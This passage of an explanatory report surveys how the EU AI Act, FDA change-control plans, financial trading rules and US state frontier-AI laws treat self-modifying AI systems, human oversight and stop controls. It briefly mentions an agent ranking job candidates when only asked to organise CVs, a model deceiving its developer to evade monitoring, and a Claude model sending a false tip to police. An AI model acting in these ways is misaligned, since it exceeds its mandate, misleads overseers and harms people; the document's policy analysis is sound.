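Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. (The paper comes from the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) The retailer's staff start using the software to decide on promotions, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification,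 because they alter the software's purpose, data and functions. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. Under the July amendment, the original vendor would have to share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing.

Schnurr's other versions of the case are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy between demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings screen, which changes who gets an interview without altering any code. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the definition is vague and leaves businesses uncertain. In June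 2026 the Commission had still not issued its guidelines. Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list the kinds of change that could matter, including new tools, weaker filters, different arrangements for human oversight, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

### Changes fixed in advance

The Act makes an exception that could matter a great deal for self-modification. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains "learning" as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An improvement loop that rewrites a prompt seems to fit that description, although the drafters probably had model training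 in mind.

Neither text specifies how precisely the provider must describe the changes. If a provider could write "the system may revise its instructions to improve its rankings", the exception would cover almost any edit. If the provider had to list every edit, no improvement loop could use the exception, because nobody knows the edits beforehand. A workable plan would probably name the parts that may change, the tests each edit must pass and the lowest acceptable scores. Schnurr notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and that providers can choose how broad those limits are.

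The Act has one advantage over approving edits one at a time. It compares the system with the version the provider originally assessed, the kind of fixed baseline Lonkar recommends. This works only if the provider keeps measuring against that version.

Comparing each system with its own baseline can still miss harm that arises from how systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's scores. The first system's vendor retrains its model under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system's alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed it.

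General-purpose agents are harder still, because many have no original assessment to compare with. The Act treats a general-purpose system as high-risk once someone changes its intended purpose to a listed one. Schnurr points out that this rule does not suit an agent that takes up such work by itself, for example by ranking candidates when an employee only asked it to organise a folder of CVs. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend the high-risk category to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines would settle which rules apply, but not which of an agent's self-edits need a new assessment.

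Under the July amendment, systems already in use before the rules apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could put a self-modifying hiring agent into service in November 2027 and argue that the agent's later prompt edits are not design changes. The amendment does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

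### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out pre-approved changes in much more detail. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the device, and the maker can then introduce them without another review.

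The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, calls for three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans and states whether people or software will implement them. A protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

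Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a hospital patient is deteriorating. The company's plan allows retraining on new records from the same types of monitor to reduce false alarms. The test uses 2,000 patients, 400 of whom deteriorated, and none of their records were used in training. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Current version | Retrained version | Required by the plan | Result |
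|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients detected | 360 of 400 (90%) | 364 of 400 (91%) | At least 88% | Pass |
| False alarms among the other patients | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 240 of 1,600 (15%) | No more than 20% | Pass |
| Deteriorating patients over 80 detected | 53 of 60 (88%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | At least 85% | Fail |

The retrained version is better overall, but the plan does not allow the company to release it, because it misses too many of the oldest patients. The company records the failure and keeps the current version in service. The drop could be due to chance, because with only 60 patients in the group, the 95% margin of error on the new figure is about 10 percentage points either way. The company should have chosen a larger group when it wrote the plan. If it kept drawing new samples until the retrained version passed, the test would lose its value.

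Some changes would fall outside this plan, however well they tested, because they go beyond what the FDA reviewed. Examples include using the software for children, predicting deterioration a day ahead instead of an hour, and adding data from a new kind of sensor. The maker would have to assess whether such a change needs a new submission, and changes this large almost certainly would. The maker also generally needs the FDA's agreement to alter the plan itself, so neither the company nor the software can lower the 85% requirement on its own.

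The FDA's guidance allows software to make changes automatically, so a self-modifying device is possible in principle. But the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from specified monitors can meet that standard, but rewriting the instructions whenever a conversation goes badly almost certainly cannot. An operator outside medicine could still use this method by having a person approve the limits and tests once and letting software apply them to each edit.

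### Who must be able to stop the system

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

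Under the Act, the provider must build the controls into the system or identify measures for the customer to take. The customer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the retailer's case, the vendor would supply the stop control, and the retailer would have to name somebody who may use it.

Article 14's phrase about a safe state matters for agents that act in several steps, such as one stopped halfway through a rebooking. The article sets no time limit for a stop and does not mention regular tests of the control. It also qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much control people get depends on the risk. It does not mention improvement loops, which need a separate switch.

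Article 14 requires an approval gate in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Financial regulators have long required firms to control automated systems. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these limits, so a trading customer cannot loosen them.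 Such controls, which Knight Capital lacked in 2012, work even if nobody has noticed a problem. The rule does not require a stop button.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require a stop control called "kill functionality". An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. For example, a firm with 3,000 open orders on five exchanges could then cancel only the 400 from one faulty algorithm.

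Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty algorithm could immediately send new orders, so the regulation also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must either be able to use the kill function themselves or always be able to reach somebody who can. These duties are narrower than those in Article 14 but easier to check, because an inspector can ask a firm to cancel every order on a test system and time it.

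The trading rules also require a person designated by senior management to approve any new algorithm or substantial update before the firm introduces it. A trading agent that substantially rewrote its own strategy overnight would need that person's approval before the market opened.

### What operators must record

The EU trading regulation comes closest to requiring the record a self-modifying system needs. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must be able to establish when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. If an improvement loop wrote the change, there is no obvious person to name as its maker. A sensible record would identify the loop, its version and the person responsible for running it. The US market access rule puts more weight on the controls. A broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at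 least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, including any that could help identify a substantial modification. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe both the changes planned in advance and the relevant changes made later. The July amendment lets smaller companies give this information on a simplified form.

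Keeping logs for six months could be too short for faults that develop slowly. If an edit in January gradually made a hiring agent less fair and a rejected applicant complained in September, the documentation might still describe the edit, but the company could lawfully have deleted the logs that showed its effects. An operator of a self-modifying system should keep the exact text of every edit for as long as anyone might challenge a decision made under it.

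### US state laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

The law requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model. Its framework must explain how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get round the company's oversight. Covering internal use matters for developers that use models to help build later models, because a law that covered only public releases would not apply to that work.

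Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and Anthropic did not report any deception of its staff.

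New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reporting. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could, for example, compare a company's promises about approving changes with its release records.

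These laws leave most of the controls to developers. California does not require the state to approve a modified model, a person to approve a model's edits to itself, or developers to have a working stop control. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Like California, New York and Illinois rely on published frameworks and incident reports. The laws mainly cover companies that train the largest models, so an airline that lets an agent rewrite its own prompt has no duties under them, even if the developer of the underlying model does.

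### Whether oversight duties assume too much

Critics argue that laws like Article 14 depend on attentive reviewers whom companies cannot reliably provide. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once a human is checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

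Measurements of reviewers' performance support the first part of this criticism. Article 14 requires neither a particular catch rate nor a test of whether reviewers catch anything.

Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it allows for inattentive reviewers. It requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. It also treats oversight as an addition to the other requirements, particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met them, so a provider cannot excuse an inaccurate system by assigning a person to oversee it. A stop control is useful even if reviewers miss most bad requests, because somebody will eventually notice a serious fault and need a way to stop the system.

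Telling reviewers about automation bias is not evidence that they overcome it. The EU's July amendment also relaxed a related duty. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level of it. A separate rule still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary government guidance published in January 2026, partly answers the critics. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and to check regularly that the oversight still works. The guidance is mainly about an agent's actions, but an organisation could also require approval before an agent makes a lasting change to itself.

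Green proposes a stricter version that would require a public body to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Applying this to Article 14 would mean testing reviewers the way the FDA expects manufacturers to test device updates, against a passing score set in advance. A retailer might have to show that its staff catch at least 80% of planted errors in the hiring software's rankings. If they caught only 14%, the retailer would have to find a safeguard that didn't depend on them.
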